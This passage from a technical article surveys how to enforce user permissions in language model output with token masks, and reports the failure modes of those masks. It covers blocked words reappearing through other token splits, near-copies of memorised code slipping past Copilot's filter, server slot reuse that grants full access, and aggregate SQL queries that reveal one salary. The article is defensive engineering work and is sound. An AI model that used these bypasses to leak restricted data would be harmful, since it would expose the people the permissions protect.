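The tools row is probably the easiest to get wrong. If an agent can't call `delete_file` but can call `run_command`, it can still delete files even though the mask enforces the list perfectly. This is a good reason to check authorisation at the resource as well.

### From words to tokens

A list of forbidden words must be translated into a rule about tokens. This is difficult because capitals and leading spaces create variants of each word, and many words have no single token. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, only 1,071 of the 2,500 prompts had a forbidden word whose preferred spelling was a single token.

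The model can also spell the same word with different tokens. A word of k letters has k − 1 gaps between letters, and each can be split or not, so there are 2^(k−1) ways to divide the word, or 32 for "salary". The model normally uses one or two of these, but blocking the usual one makes the others more likely.

Suppose the payroll example had a fifth candidate, the fragment "sal", with a logit of 0. Its probability would be 1.5%. If the software blocks the token "salary", the remaining exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, so the probability of "sal" rises to 1/12.1, or 8.3%. After "sal", the most likely next token is "ary". The user could therefore get the forbidden column in about one query in twelve, even though the software blocks the token "salary" every time.

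Matching characters instead of tokens closes this gap:

1. The software keeps track of the longest ending of the text so far that is also the beginning of a forbidden word.
2. For each candidate token, it adds the token's characters one at a time and updates that ending.
3. If this completes a forbidden word, it masks the token.

After "sal", the software masks the token "ary" because it would complete "salary", but it leaves "mon" available so the model can still write "salmon". This covers all 32 ways to split "salary", because each produces the same six characters in a row. The Aho-Corasick algorithm, from 1975, can search for a list of words in a single pass. The result for each token depends only on the ending from step 1, so the software can calculate the masks once and store them.

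*Trie Automata* uses the same algorithm the other way round, searching the permitted names for every place where a token from the vocabulary fits. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) similarly combines a pattern with the vocabulary so that the model can write only matching text, using any sequence of tokens that spells it. Researchers have therefore largely solved the problem of alternative splits for allowlists.

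In prose, each step that helps a blocklist catch more disguised words also makes it catch more innocent text. The software can ignore capitals by converting everything to lower case before comparing. It could also ignore spaces, to catch "s a l a r y", but it would then find "salary" inside "universal aryl", which a chemist might write.

Short names are also hard to block. If a user may not see anything about a colleague called Li, a rule that blocks those two letters also blocks "Lisbon". The software can avoid this by matching only whole words, but whether "Li" is a whole word depends on the next character, which hasn't been generated yet. The software must either block "Li" immediately, which also prevents "Lisbon", or wait and let the name appear in the text.

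In inflected languages, a word can take many forms. The Czech word *plat* (salary) becomes *platu* or *platem* in other grammatical cases. A rule that blocks only the whole word *plat* misses both, while a rule that blocks everything starting with *plat* also blocks *platnost* (validity) and *platina* (platinum). Jon, Varis and colleagues studied this problem for English-to-Czech translation in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*. When they prohibited a word, the model sometimes produced it in a different inflection. Constraints based on word stems reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

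### Fixed stems and whole words in the Taboo study

Candussio and colleagues compared blocking early with waiting for the whole word in a study based on the game Taboo. They had two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, describe the target words on 194 Italian Taboo cards in up to 30 words. They ran gpt-oss-20b with and without reasoning.

The software builds the fixed block before the model starts writing. It reduces each forbidden word to its stem, then bans every token that starts with a stem or is itself the start of one. On one card, the target was *accipicchia*, an exclamation of surprise, and the forbidden list included the phrase *per la miseria*. The software treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as forbidden stems and banned 2,171 tokens. The model could no longer use common prepositions and articles, or unrelated words such as *larghezza* (width). This was an extreme case,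 though the phrase that caused it was ordinary. On average, the software banned 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of 262,145.

The whole-word check runs after the model finishes each word and compares that word's stem with the forbidden ones. If the stem matches, the software backtracks to the start of the word, blocks its first token at that position only, and lets the model continue. On the *accipicchia* card, this left *per* and *la* available.

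The table shows the percentage of valid descriptions. A valid description contains no forbidden word, no related form and not the target word itself.

| Model | No rule | Written instruction | Fixed block | Whole-word check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |

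The fixed block let no forbidden word or related form through with any model. The whole-word check also let none through with Gemma, but with gpt-oss-20b it let violations through in 0.5% of descriptions without reasoning and 1.5% with reasoning.

Most of the other failures involved the target word, which wasn't on the list. The prompts never told the models to avoid it, since a player who says it has obviously lost. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave away the target word on 17.5% of cards under either block, compared with 12.9% with no rule and 3.1% with the written instruction. With reasoning, the instruction alone beat both blocks, mainly because of these target-word failures. A company would make a similar mistake if it blocked "salary", "wage" and "pay" but forgot to block the figures themselves.

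Candussio and colleagues also measured whether the descriptions worked. They gave each one to a model without the target or the forbidden words and checked whether the target's first token was among the model's ten most likely guesses. These are the percentages with Gemma as the guesser:

| Describing model | No rule | Written instruction | Fixed block | Whole-word check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.7 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 17.0 |
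| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 17.5 | 18.6 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 21.6 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |

In every row, both blocks led to more successful guesses than the instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instructed model becomes too cautious and says little, while a blocked model has to find a precise paraphrase. The middle row is less convincing, because the target word should be easier to guess from a description that contains it. The result in that row also reversed when gpt-oss-20b was the guesser, with 2.1% success under either block and 3.6% under the instruction.

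Human guessers also did better with descriptions written under the blocks, identifying 38.1% of targets, compared with 23.4% for descriptions written under the instruction. These percentages fit 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, so chance could explain the gap. People guessed 85% to 95% of targets when other people wrote the descriptions.

Precise paraphrases help a Taboo player, but they undermine a permission over facts because the company wants to protect the idea, not just the word. A model that can't write a forbidden word but can still lead a reader to the idea behind it has complied only with the word list.

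With the blocks in place, the models also switched out of Italian in about 6% of the descriptions, while the instructed models never did. An English blocklist for a multilingual model therefore needs translations of every entry.

Candussio and colleagues also tried steering Gemma's internal representations away from the forbidden concepts, but only 55.7% of the descriptions were valid, far fewer than with either block. They tested fairly small models in one language and always selected the most likely token, so the exact rates may not carry over to a larger assistant.

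### Exact blocks on memorised text

Companies may also want to block whole passages, such as a confidential memo or copyrighted text that the model has memorised. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a block in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* and showed that it guarantees little.

The MemFree method works with n-grams, sequences of n tokens. Before adding each token to the output, the software checks whether it would complete an n-gram from the training data. If so, the software sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. In the main experiments, n was 10, and the blocklist contained sequences that appeared at least ten times in the Pile, an 800 GB collection of text.

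The software searches this large collection quickly with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a sequence it contains but sometimes reports a match by mistake. The software therefore blocks every sequence in the filter and occasionally a harmless one. The filter took up 1.6 GB, or 40.5 GB if it also included sequences that appeared only once.

A model can satisfy a block on ten-token sequences by changing one token in every ten, so it can still copy 45 tokens of a 50-token passage. Nobody trained the models to make these changes. When MemFree blocked the exact token, the next most likely one was often a misspelling, a different space or punctuation mark, or "&" in place of "and".

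Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, giving each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and comparing the next 50 it generated with the original. MemFree made the outputs much less similar to the originals when the model would otherwise have copied them. But the average BLEU score, which measures overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed around 0.6 for every model size. In 0.16% of cases, MemFree noticeably increased the similarity.

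GitHub's Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, had the same weakness. Its optional filter withheld suggestions if about 150 characters matched public code. The filter blocked a well-known function from the game *Quake* when the prompt used the function's original form. When the prompt used French variable names, Copilot reproduced the function with French names, and the filter let it through. For some prompts copied unchanged from public files, Copilot made small changes to capitals or spacing on its own, which also got the code past the filter.

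A smaller n leaves less room for near copies but blocks more ordinary language. At n = 3, a long blocklist would include phrases as common as "one of the". Choosing n is even harder for permissions, because a restricted name or salary may be only two or three tokens long. A ten-token rule protects it only if the words around it match too.

Later papers still use MemFree as a standard comparison, but none of them restores the stronger guarantee. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes MemFree as "hard removal" of listed n-grams. *SCOPE* (2025) says it prevents verbatim repeats but may miss paraphrases or minor edits. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) tests it with n between 3 and 10 and builds the blocklist from the single most relevant passage in a collection, which is closer to how a company might use MemFree.

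Lawyers now also distinguish verbatim from near-verbatim copies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a work even when nobody can extract the work verbatim. The US test for copyright infringement is substantial similarity, so a near-verbatim copy may still infringe.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit with unlearning, which retrains a model to forget certain texts. Exact matches fell from nearly all outputs to none, and two measures of overlap fell from almost 1 to between 0.15 and 0.20, but these measures couldn't show whether the characters and plot were too close to the original. Unlearning changes the model instead of blocking tokens, but with either method, outputs can pass an exact-match test and still contain the protected content in another form.

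### When the server doesn't apply the rule

A correct rule can still fail if the server applies it to the wrong request or doesn't apply it at all. The documentation for current servers describes several ways this can happen.

vLLM keeps each request's settings in a numbered slot and reuses the slot when the request ends. It doesn't tell the processor that the old request has gone, so the processor must overwrite everything in the slot when a new one arrives. Suppose the head of payroll's request leaves slot 7 and a restricted user's request takes it over. If the processor writes to the slot only when a request brings its own settings, and this one arrives without any, the restricted user inherits full access to salaries.

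The example processor in the vLLM documentation avoids this by overwriting the slot every time. But if a request has no setting, the example writes a value that means "disabled". That default is sensible for an optional feature but dangerous for a permission, because a user whose policy is missing then gets unrestricted output. vLLM also lets a processor validate a request's settings before generation begins and reject the request if they are invalid. A permission processor should use this step to reject any request without a policy.

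The processor also indicates whether it needs to change the logits for each request, and vLLM skips this stage when no request in the batch needs it. If a processor wrongly indicates that a restricted request needs no changes, the rule may still work when another request in the batch keeps the stage running, but fail when the restricted request runs alone. Developers should therefore test permission rules on both single requests and mixed batches.

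vLLM reorders the rows of the logits table at every step, so a processor that assumes row 7 always belongs to the request in slot 7 will eventually apply one user's permissions to another user.

#### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by using a method that needs little compute to draft several tokens, which the main model then checks together. A request then has one row in the table for each draft token. Each row represents a different point in the text, so it may need a different mask.

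Suppose the user may read home_city but not home_address, and the draft is "home" followed by "_address". The first token's row should allow "home", and the second's should block "_address". If the processor computes one mask from the text before the draft and applies it to both rows, the mask won't block "_address", because "home" isn't in that text yet, and the forbidden name will get through. The processor has to compute the second row's mask as if "home" were already in the text. vLLM supplies the input tokens and positions for each step, so a processor has the information to do this, but one written for a single row per request may not use it.

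#### Separate servers for reading and writing

Large deployments often split the work between prefill servers, which read the prompt, and decode servers, which write the answer. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models across many machines, turns on logits processors only on decode servers and on servers that do both jobs, according to the company's *Logits Processing*.

The rule belongs on the decode server as long as that server picks every token. If the prefill server picks the first token instead, the rule doesn't apply to it, and that token can be a restricted name. A developer can test for this by blocking a token that the model nearly always writes first and checking whether it still appears.

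Some processors also need to keep state from earlier steps, such as their position in a prefix tree. vLLM describes its processors as stateful and updates them at every step. If a request moves to another server without that state, the processor may restart from the top of the tree halfway through a name and allow the wrong tokens.

A safer design recomputes its position from the text every time. The privacy method in *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* is stateless in this way, so no state can carry over from one request to another. Recomputing the position requires access to the text so far. vLLM gives processors the token history, but SGLang, another model server, doesn't pass them a request's generated tokens, according to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* page for SGLang. The same permission rule may therefore need a different design on each server.

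### Reasoning text and hosted models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers may leave that text unconstrained. Candussio and colleagues did so deliberately, because only the final description counted in the game. But if an application shows the reasoning to the user or stores it in a log that the wrong people can read, a salary in the reasoning has leaked even if the answer omits it. The developer has to apply the rule to the reasoning too, or make sure that only people with the right permission can read it.

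A processor that applies only to the answer also has to detect where the reasoning ends. With the blocks active, gpt-oss-20b used up its 2,048 tokens on 2.1% of the Taboo cards before it produced a description. An answer-only rule would never have started on those cards, so an application that displayed the unfinished output would have shown text generated without the rule.

A developer using a hosted model can't install a processor on the provider's server. The provider may offer a setting such as `logit_bias`, but it stays the same throughout generation, so it can't follow a prefix tree or match a word across several tokens. The developer can only use a fixed block, like the one that banned 2,171 tokens for one Taboo card. If the provider offers no such setting for a model, the developer can't enforce a token rule at all.

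A prompt instruction used as a fallback can make the restricted word more likely by naming it. This happened in over a quarter of the failures in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. For critical applications, the paper recommends combining constraints during generation with a filter on the output.

### Control of the processor

The trusted component that fills in each user's policy must also be the only route to the model server. vLLM's documentation shows clients sending a processor's settings in the request body, so a user who can reach the server directly could choose their own permissions.

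Constraints can also cause harm. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns that people could misuse its method to generate valid but malicious tool calls or database queries. Constraints set by an untrusted caller can also weaken a model's own refusals, so the operator must control the constraints.

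## What blocking does to the rest of the answer

Even a mask that blocks exactly the right tokens can change which permitted answer the user gets. This happens because the remaining tokens keep their original relative probabilities, regardless of how likely each one is to lead to a permitted ending.

### Two permitted queries

Suppose the payroll assistant has to pick a table and then a column in it. It picks table X, the payroll table, with probability 0.9 and table Y, the staff directory, with probability 0.1. This user may read only one column of X, the pay date, which the model would pick with probability 0.01 after picking X. The user may read most of Y, so after picking Y the model would pick a permitted column with probability 0.9.

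A mask allows both tables, because each has a permitted column. The assistant therefore picks table X 90% of the time, and since the mask then allows only the pay date column, those users get a list of pay dates.

Now suppose that the software lets the model write whole queries, discards any that break the policy, and samples again.

| Query | Probability | Share of permitted queries |
|---|---|---|
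| X, then a permitted column | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9.1% |
| Y, then a permitted column | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 90.9% |

The two probabilities add up to 0.099, so the software needs about 10 attempts for each query it accepts. Users get X only 9% of the time, which is how often the model picks X when it complies with the policy. Checking finished output therefore preserves how often the model picks each compliant query, but it is slow. Limiting retries makes it faster, but with four attempts, only 34% of requests would get a query.

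Discarding and resampling makes every permitted query about 10 times as likely. The mask makes the pay date query 100 times as likely and the directory queries only 1.1 times as likely, so it raises probabilities most on the paths where it blocks the most.

Neither method lets the model answer a question that the policy forbids. But if the request was permitted and the model began its answer badly, the mask can prevent it from recovering.

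### The exact correction

Alpay and Senturk, whose soundness theorem guarantees that masked output is permitted, also prove that masking doesn't in general give the model's true conditional distribution, meaning its distribution over outputs given that the whole output is permitted. Let h be the probability that the output will end up permitted, and h(v) the same probability if the next token is v. The correct probability of v is:

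p(v) × h(v) / h

In the example, h is 0.099 and h(X) is 0.01, so the correct probability of X is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099, or 0.091. The mask leaves out h(v), so it gives the correct probabilities only when h(v) is the same for every allowed token.

This condition helps identify the permissions for which a mask distorts the answer. If "area" and "status" are equally likely to lead to a permitted query, blocking "salary" keeps their relative probabilities correct. The mask distorts the answer when a permitted beginning usually leads to a forbidden ending, as with the name of a table in which almost every column is restricted.

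Alpay and Senturk also bound the distortion at a single step. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions P and Q is Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)). The divergence of the masked distribution from the correct one is at most the natural logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest h(v). Here the ratio is 90, so the bound is 4.5, and the actual divergence is 1.8. The bound is most useful when the allowed tokens have similar chances of leading to a permitted ending, because it then shows that masking causes little distortion.

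### Why software can't simply calculate it

Finding h is hard because it is a sum over every way the output could continue, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that no fast method works for all models unless some problems widely believed to be hard turn out to be easy.

They begin with a related task, finding the single most probable complete output, and show that it is NP-hard. Their proof uses the satisfiability problem: given a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, is there a setting of the variables that makes it true? They build a language model that works like this:

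1. It writes m random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, as a setting of the variables.
2. If the setting makes the formula true, the model ends the output.
3. If not, it adds one of two filler tokens at random and then ends.

An output that makes the formula true has probability 2⁻ᵐ, and any other output has half that. So if the formula can be true, the most probable output contains a setting that makes it true. A fast method for finding that output would solve every satisfiability problem quickly, which no known method can do. Finding the most probable output is still NP-hard when a rule restricts which tokens may appear at each position.

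For sampling, Pachet and Roy show that even calculating the total probability of all outputs of a given length is #P-hard. In their construction, you can work out from this total how many settings make the formula true, and counting them is at least as hard as finding one. The correction h is the same kind of total.

The proofs assume that the method must work for every formula and every model with a compact description and exact next-token probabilities that can be calculated quickly. They concern the worst case, so they don't show that a short payroll query is hard. For example, if a user may read only twenty columns, the software can have the model score all twenty full names and choose one at random, with probability proportional to its score. That removes the distortion within the name, although a later part of the query may bring it back.

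The results also don't rule out retrying, which gives exact samples without calculating h, but they help explain why it can take so long. If a report needs 30 choices and the model complies with probability 0.8 at each, only about one report in 800 passes.

### Looking ahead and reweighting

When software can't calculate h, it can estimate it. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) estimate h in two stages in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*.

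The starting point is the stricter mask, which counts the remaining tokens. To build it, the software works backwards through a finite automaton to find which states can still reach an ending in time. This mask doesn't help with X and Y, because both can lead to a permitted ending and a yes-or-no test can't show that one is 90 times more likely to do so.

Developers then train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model with a fixed number of internal states, to imitate the language model. Because the number of states is fixed, software can combine the imitation with the automaton and calculate the imitation's exact chance of reaching a permitted ending. Even a rough estimate helps. If the estimated chance is 0.02 after X and 0.8 after Y, the assistant picks X 18% of the time instead of 90%. However, developers have to train an extra model for each language model, and any error in the imitation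 leaves some distortion.

Sequential Monte Carlo takes a different approach and develops several partial outputs, called particles, at once. With an ordinary mask, each step goes as follows:

1. The software extends every particle by one token under the mask.
2. It weights each particle by the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens at that step.
3. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that it copies some and drops others.

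With 100 particles, about 90 begin with X and 10 with Y. At the next step each X particle gets a weight of 0.01 and each Y particle 0.9, so the totals are 0.9 and 9. X's share falls to about 9%, which is the correct share. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same procedure to constraints that score each text 1 or 0, the form a permission policy would take.

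The method approaches the true distribution as the number of particles grows, but with few particles the result can be far from it. With 10 particles, there is a 35% chance that none begins with Y, and no later weighting can then restore Y. Retrying whole queries would give an exact result for about the same work. Reweighting is more useful for long outputs, because it drops unpromising ones before they are finished.

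Dang and colleagues combined their lookahead with sequential Monte Carlo and tested it on function calls, database queries, and text that had to contain given keywords. The combination came close to the true distribution with significantly fewer particles than ordinary masking. The constraints covered syntax and keywords, not user permissions.

### Why a soft bias doesn't solve the problem

A soft bias distorts the answer less than a mask does, but only because it lets some violations through.

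Let α be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at one step, which *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls the feasible mass. That paper and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) both derive that, of all distributions that give forbidden tokens zero probability, the masked one is the closest to the model's own, with a KL divergence of −ln α. Any closer distribution must therefore give forbidden tokens some probability.

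In the original payroll example, α is 0.169, so blocking "salary" moves the distribution by 1.78. A bias of −3 moves it by only 0.97 but leaves "salary" with a probability of 20%. A bias of −10 cuts that probability to 0.02% but moves the distribution by 1.775. A bias strong enough to be useful as a permission therefore moves the distribution almost as far as a hard block does.

The same happens with the two tables. If the software applies a bias of −3 to the forbidden columns, the model still picks X 90% of the time and then usually writes a forbidden column anyway.

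| Method | Permitted queries that use X | Queries that break the policy | Work per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 90% | 0 | 1 query |
| Retry until one passes | 9% | 0 | about 10 queries |
| Lookahead with the rough estimates above | 18% | 0 | 1 query, plus the estimates |
| 10 particles | 39% | 0 | 10 queries in parallel |
| 100 particles | about 10% | 0 | 100 queries in parallel |
| Bias of −3 on forbidden columns | 60% | 75% | 1 query |

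A developer could combine the bias with an exact filter, which would discard the 75% of queries that break the policy. Getting an accepted query would then take about four attempts instead of ten. This leaks nothing, but 60% of the accepted queries still use X.

### Drafting before constraining

Reddy and colleagues try to prevent the conflict with a method called Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding. The model first writes a draft with no constraints, then writes the final answer under a mask, with the draft in its prompt. The draft doesn't change which tokens the mask allows, but it can make the allowed tokens more likely, so the mask has less probability to remove.

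They tested models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and logic problems that required answers in a strict format. An answer counted only if it was correct and valid. Average accuracy across six models and four test sets rose from 32.9% with masking alone to 43.5% with a draft. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The draft column counts correct answers regardless of format, and the extra time was measured in a separate run on four of the models.

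| Model | Free draft | Mask alone | Draft, then mask | Extra time over mask alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 15.0 | 38.2 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 46.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 28.6 | 35.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 | – |

The extra text explains only part of the gain. When both methods used the same total number of tokens, drafting still scored higher on all three models tested, though by only 3.6 points on the 8-billion-parameter model.

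*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested a similar approach, in which the model answers freely and then rewrites its answer in the required format. Across 72 combinations of model, task and format, the approach significantly improved accuracy in 42 and reduced it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. It roughly doubled the number of tokens.

Drafting may work less well for permissions. A draft helps when it makes the permitted tokens more likely. A free draft of a mathematical solution does this because it contains the answer that the final version needs. But if a user asks for salaries they aren't permitted to see, a free draft will probably name the salary column, which makes that column more likely in the final query, so the mask has to remove more probability. The second step also rarely repairs a bad draft. In the tests by Reddy and colleagues, at most 3.3%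 of wrong drafts led to a correct final answer.

An unconstrained draft can leak restricted data just as unconstrained reasoning text can, so it needs the same protection. A developer could give the model a list of permitted columns before it drafts, and discard any draft that names a column not on the list.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Developers usually describe a required format in the prompt and also enforce it with a mask. Comparing the result with free text measures the combined effect of the prompt and the mask. To separate the two effects, researchers add a third condition, in which the prompt asks for the format but nothing enforces it.

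Lee and colleagues measured the separate effects of requesting a format and enforcing it. They tested six open models of 3 billion to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations with a significant loss or gain, 36 already showed it with the prompt alone. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, so for the open models it seemed worth the additional loss of accuracy.

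Two other studies suggest the opposite. Reddy and colleagues ran the same three conditions on MATH500, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran them on 200 GSM8K problems with the models' reasoning mode turned off.

| Study | Models | Points lost by asking | Further points lost by enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | average of six | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Reddy and colleagues | average of six | 3.1 | 19.7 |
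| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Qwen3 8B | small or none | 1.2 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | gpt-oss-20b | small or none | 4.4 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Llama 3.1 8B | small or none | 25.3 |

The studies used different models, formats and scoring rules, and it isn't clear which of these matters most. The effect of enforcement can also vary for the same model across two sets of mathematics problems. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, enforcement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25.3 points on GSM8K but only 9.4 on MATH500.

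The evidence from newer models is also mixed. Lee and colleagues found that three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy, on average, when asked for a format. But when the server enforced XML on GPT-5.4 nano, its math accuracy fell by 59 points. The model often skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem. Enforcing JSON caused no such loss, and Lee and colleagues think this is because the model's training on structured output had concentrated on JSON.

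The claim that enforcement barely affects the rest of the answer is therefore too strong. A developer has to measure the effect with the model and format they plan to use, and again when either changes.

### From formats to permissions

All of these accuracy figures come from tests of format rules, which restrict how the model may write an answer but leave every answer available in some form. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calls or code, where a constraint determines whether the output is correct, not just how it is presented. Permissions are even further from what they tested, because a permission can remove the answer itself.

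The formulas for h and α still apply here, since they hold for any set of permitted outputs. They suggest that how much enforcing a permission changes the answer depends heavily on the request. The mask changes almost nothing when a user asks for employees' areas, because the model gives "salary" little probability, but it removes most of what the model would have written when the user asks for salaries.

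Lee's separate study of tool choice suggests roughly when this begins to matter. When the mask removed less than about 48% of the model's probability for the first token, the amount removed didn't predict how much accuracy fell, but above that point it predicted the loss strongly. The threshold is imprecise, with a range of 32% to 52%, and comes from models of at most 4 billion parameters. The mask in the payroll example removes 83%, which is above that range.

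A developer could use the total probability of the permitted tokens to decide when to refuse. If it is very low, the model would probably have done something the policy forbids, and a refusal may serve the user better than whichever permitted query is left. No study here tests that rule, and the threshold would need tuning, because a permitted token can also have a low probability just because the model is more likely to use a different format.

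The wording of the prompt matters for permissions as well. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) asked models to avoid certain words, without masking anything, and found a larger loss of quality than earlier work had found for format requests. Avoiding words is closer to following a permission than producing JSON is, so this result is a reason not to list forbidden names in the prompt. But the model still needs some guidance. Lee and colleagues left out the condition with a mask and no instruction because it produced incoherent text. The most promising combination is probably a prompt that describes what this user may ask for and a mask that enforces it.

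Testing that combination requires two scores. The first measures accuracy on requests that the policy allows, where any drop is harm caused by the mask. The second covers requests that the policy forbids, and it should check whether the user got a clear refusal or a query that answers a different question without the user being told, since matching the model's original answer would be the wrong standard.

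## Leakage, usefulness and cost measured side by side

Miyamoto and colleagues came close to scoring permitted and forbidden requests separately when they tested PCC-SQL, their system for column permissions in database queries. They ran it and four rival methods on the same questions under the same policies, so their results allow a direct comparison of leakage, usefulness and cost. Of two other studies from 2026, MENTOR delivers one policy as either text feedback or a token mask, and CoDA compares carefully made policies with model-written ones.

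### Permissions that depend on how a query uses a column

Many access rules either let a user read a column or don't. PCC-SQL also considers what the query does with the column. It distinguishes four roles and gives each column one of four policies:

| Policy | Output | Join condition | Filter | Inside COUNT, SUM or AVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ConditionOnly | no | yes | yes | no |
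| AggregateOnly | no | no | no | yes |
| Hidden | no | no | no | no |

These finer policies allow many more queries. In Spider-CU, one of the test collections, 66.2% of the reference queries comply with the four-way policies, compared with 36.8% if each column were either public or hidden.

Suppose "salary" is AggregateOnly in the payroll database, while "name" and "department" are public. At each step the software does the following:

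1. It rereads the whole query so far and works out the current clause, the tables in scope, whether an aggregate function is open, and whether a column name or a keyword comes next. Miyamoto and colleagues call this part the state tracker.
2. From this state it works out the role that the next column would have.
3. It looks up every column's policy. The columns that may take this role form the allowed set.
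4. It masks every token that can't continue one of the allowed names, using a prefix tree. A second check on the text of the tokens covers spellings that the tree misses.

If the user asks for the average salary in each department, the model writes `SELECT department, AVG(` and the tracker finds an open aggregate function, where `salary` is allowed. After the closing bracket, the role changes back to output and the mask blocks `salary` again. It also blocks `salary` after `WHERE`, so the model can't write a query for everyone who earns more than 60,000. In a `HAVING` clause, which filters grouped results, the software counts brackets to distinguish `AVG(salary) > 50000`, which the policy permits, from `salary > 50000`, which it doesn't.

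Because the software rereads the query at every step, it needs no stored state.

PCC-SQL forces EOS and returns REFUSE in four situations: the query uses unsupported SQL, it refers to a column from a table that isn't in scope, the finished query fails final validation, or no column is allowed where the query needs one.

The policy permits some queries that reveal one person's salary, and the mask can't block them. For example, a user can ask for AVG(salary) with the filter name = 'Maria'. The mask allows this query because it uses "salary" only inside AVG and filters on a public column, but the average covers only Maria, so the result is her salary. A database rule that rejects averages over small groups would stop this query. It wouldn't necessarily stop a user who asks for the department's total pay, asks again for the total without Maria, and subtracts. Miyamoto and colleagues exclude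 both inference across several queries and privacy standards that depend on group size from their guarantee.

### The test and its results

The tests used three collections of questions about databases. Spider-CU has 1,034 questions and BIRD-CU has 1,534, and both use the four-way policies. The third, Spider-ACL, is Klisura and colleagues' Spider collection, in which columns are either public or hidden. PCC-SQL ran on three open models: Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. In all the tests, the models picked the most probable token at each step.

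There were four baselines:

- **Direct prompting:** the prompt states the policy, and the model writes a query or REFUSE.
- **Retries:** after a violation, the software tells the model which column it misused and asks again, up to three times.
- **Verifier:** the same model reads the finished query and decides whether to permit it.
- **IterGen:** an existing system that backtracks. It goes back to the start of an offending name and generates again with a general penalty on repeating itself.

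The table shows results for Qwen 7B on Spider-CU. All columns are percentages except the tokens.

| Method | Leakage | Coverage | Recovery | Tokens per question | Correct on permitted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 30.66 | 50.10 | 2.86 | 525 | 58.8 |
| Three retries | 0.39 | 50.19 | 3.14 | 740 | 59.1 |
| Verifier | 12.96 | 28.05 | 0.86 | 990 | 34.5 |
| IterGen | 2.32 | 55.80 | 17.43 | 538 | 59.2 |
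| PCC-SQL | 0.00 | 88.69 | 88.00 | 521 | 47.2 |

Coverage is the share of all questions for which the system returned a working query that obeys the policy. Recovery is the same share among the 350 questions whose reference query breaks the policy, so the model has to find a safe alternative. The last column is execution accuracy, the share of the other 684 questions for which the system's query returned the same data as the reference query.

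PCC-SQL is clearly the best method on leakage and coverage. It leaked nothing with any of the three models on any of the three collections. Its coverage with Qwen 7B was 78.0% on BIRD-CU and 86.6% on Spider-ACL, compared with 31.9% and 35.6% for direct prompting. Coverage was lower with DeepSeek, as low as 49.0% on BIRD-CU, because the model was less able to write the query in a permitted way.

PCC-SQL also makes only one model call per question, and its token use is within 10% of direct prompting's. The token count doesn't include the time the software spends rereading the query and building a mask at every step.

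The verifier missed more than a third of the leaks and rejected many good queries, so coverage fell by 22 points. Each model was checking its own work here. Klisura and colleagues had better results when a stronger model checked a weaker one.

### How much the zero is worth

An exact check on finished queries guarantees zero leakage here, just as a mask does. Adding this check to direct prompting would cut leakage from 30.66% to zero without changing its 50.10% coverage or its use of 525 tokens.

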